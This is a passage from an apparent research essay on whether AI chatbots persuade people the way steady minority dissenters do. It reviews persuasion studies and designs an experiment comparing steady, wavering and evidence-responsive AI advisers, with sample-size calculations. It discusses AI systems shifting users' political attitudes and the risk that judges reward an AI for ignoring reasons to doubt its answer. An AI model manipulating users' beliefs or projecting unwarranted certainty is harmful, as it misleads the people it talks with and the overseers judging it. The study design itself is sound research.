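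AI companies can also measure how often persuasion could happen in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026. According to Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of them concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. They also propose that outsiders regularly send a chatbot the same questions to see whether its answers become more political. Such an audit could detect that a company had changed its chatbot's position but wouldn't measure the effect on users.

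None of this was designed to test minority influence, and the usual design can address only some of the four predictions.

| Prediction | Could the usual test detect it? |
| --- | --- |
| A steady dissenter moves people more than a wavering one | No, because no model has instructions to waver |
| The change is larger in private than in public | No, because people give all their ratings in private |
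| The change is larger on related questions | Only if researchers add such questions |
| The change is larger some time later | Yes, if there is a follow-up |

On the last prediction, the large follow-ups found effects that stayed level or shrank. The conspiracy study also offers evidence on related questions, because participants in its first part rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Belief in the theories they had not discussed fell by 3.05 points and was still 2.46 points below the starting level two months later. In the control group it rose by 1.64 points at first, so the initial difference between the groups was about 4.7 points. The conversation did have an indirect effect, but it was much smaller than the 16.8-point effect on the theory under discussion, whereas conversion theory predicts that the indirect effect will be larger.

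The comparison is not an entirely fair test of the theory, since the AI was defending the view that most people hold and was a dissenter only from the participant's point of view. People who give up one conspiracy theory because of the evidence may also have ordinary reasons to doubt others, so a change on related questions need not involve the process that Moscovici described.

Agreement ratings can also miss other kinds of influence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI could make people less confident in their political beliefs but not more, and that the loss of confidence lasted up to 21 days. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Arguing with information about the issue was among the most effective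 ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition.

### An experiment that would vary steadiness

A better test would give every participant the same arguments and vary only how the AI adviser holds its position. Suppose the question is again whether koalas are bears, although a real experiment would need harder questions. The adviser answers that they are marsupials and gives one argument in each of five turns. After turn two, every participant reads a note that an old guidebook calls the koala a "native bear". After turn four, they all read another, explaining that settlers chose the name based on the animal's appearance.

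Chance decides which adviser each person meets:

- **Steady:** it is equally sure of its answer in all five turns.
- **Wavering:** it says in turns two and four that it is no longer sure, without giving a reason, and then returns to its answer.
- **Evidence-responsive:** it becomes less sure after the first note, stays that way for turns three and four, and becomes sure again after the second. Each time, it points to the note as its reason.

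The last two advisers express doubt equally often, so they differ mainly in whether the doubt makes sense. All three advisers end with the same answer. A fourth group chats about an unrelated topic, which shows how much opinions drift without an adviser.

The researchers would make the adviser a minority by choosing questions on which few people give its answer and telling participants how few. They would also need to ask participants afterwards whether they noticed the adviser's doubts and what they thought had caused those doubts. Sasaki and Inaba expected their listening agent to influence people only if those people clearly saw its change of mind as a response to persuasion. The same may be true of an adviser that responds to evidence.

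At the end of the conversation, a random half of each group would tell the adviser in the chat what they now think, as a public measure. Right afterward, everyone would privately rate the answer from 0 to 100, along with a related claim the adviser never mentioned, such as that red pandas are bears. A month later, everyone would rate both again without the adviser.

If the steady adviser does better than the wavering one but no better than the evidence-responsive one, people are probably penalising unexplained doubt, which is fairly sensible. It would be more worrying if the steady adviser also did better than the evidence-responsive one, because human judges would then be rewarding an AI for ignoring a reason to doubt its answer.

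### How many people it would need

Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 points between two advisers. They use the usual 5% significance threshold and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. Four groups would need about 4,360 people with complete data. The 2026 British follow-up reached 2,782 of 4,055 people, or 69%. A study with the same losses would have to recruit about 1,590 people per group, or roughly 6,350 in all.

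Adjusting for the first rating would reduce these numbers. If people's ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.7, about 560 people per group would be enough for the immediate comparison. The researchers should still plan for the larger number, because 3 points is a fairly large effect to expect from steadiness alone. PsyPost describes American election experiments in which a whole conversation with a chatbot moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points.

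If the effect fades, detecting it after a month requires more people. Suppose steadiness adds 3 points at first and 40% of that remains after a month, as in the 2025 policy study. Detecting the remaining 1.2-point difference would take about 6,800 people per group. If the difference doubled to 6 points, as a strong version of conversion theory might predict, about 270 per group would be enough. An experiment with 1,090 per group could therefore detect substantial growth, but a null result at one month would not mean that the effect of steadiness had vanished.

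For AI debate, the researchers would also want to know whether steadiness helps false answers as much as true ones. They could have the advisers defend a true answer to half the participants and a false one to the rest. Detecting a 3-point difference between the effects of steadiness on true and false answers would take about four times as many people, or 4,360 per group. If each person discussed one true and one false answer on separate topics, about half that number would probably be enough.
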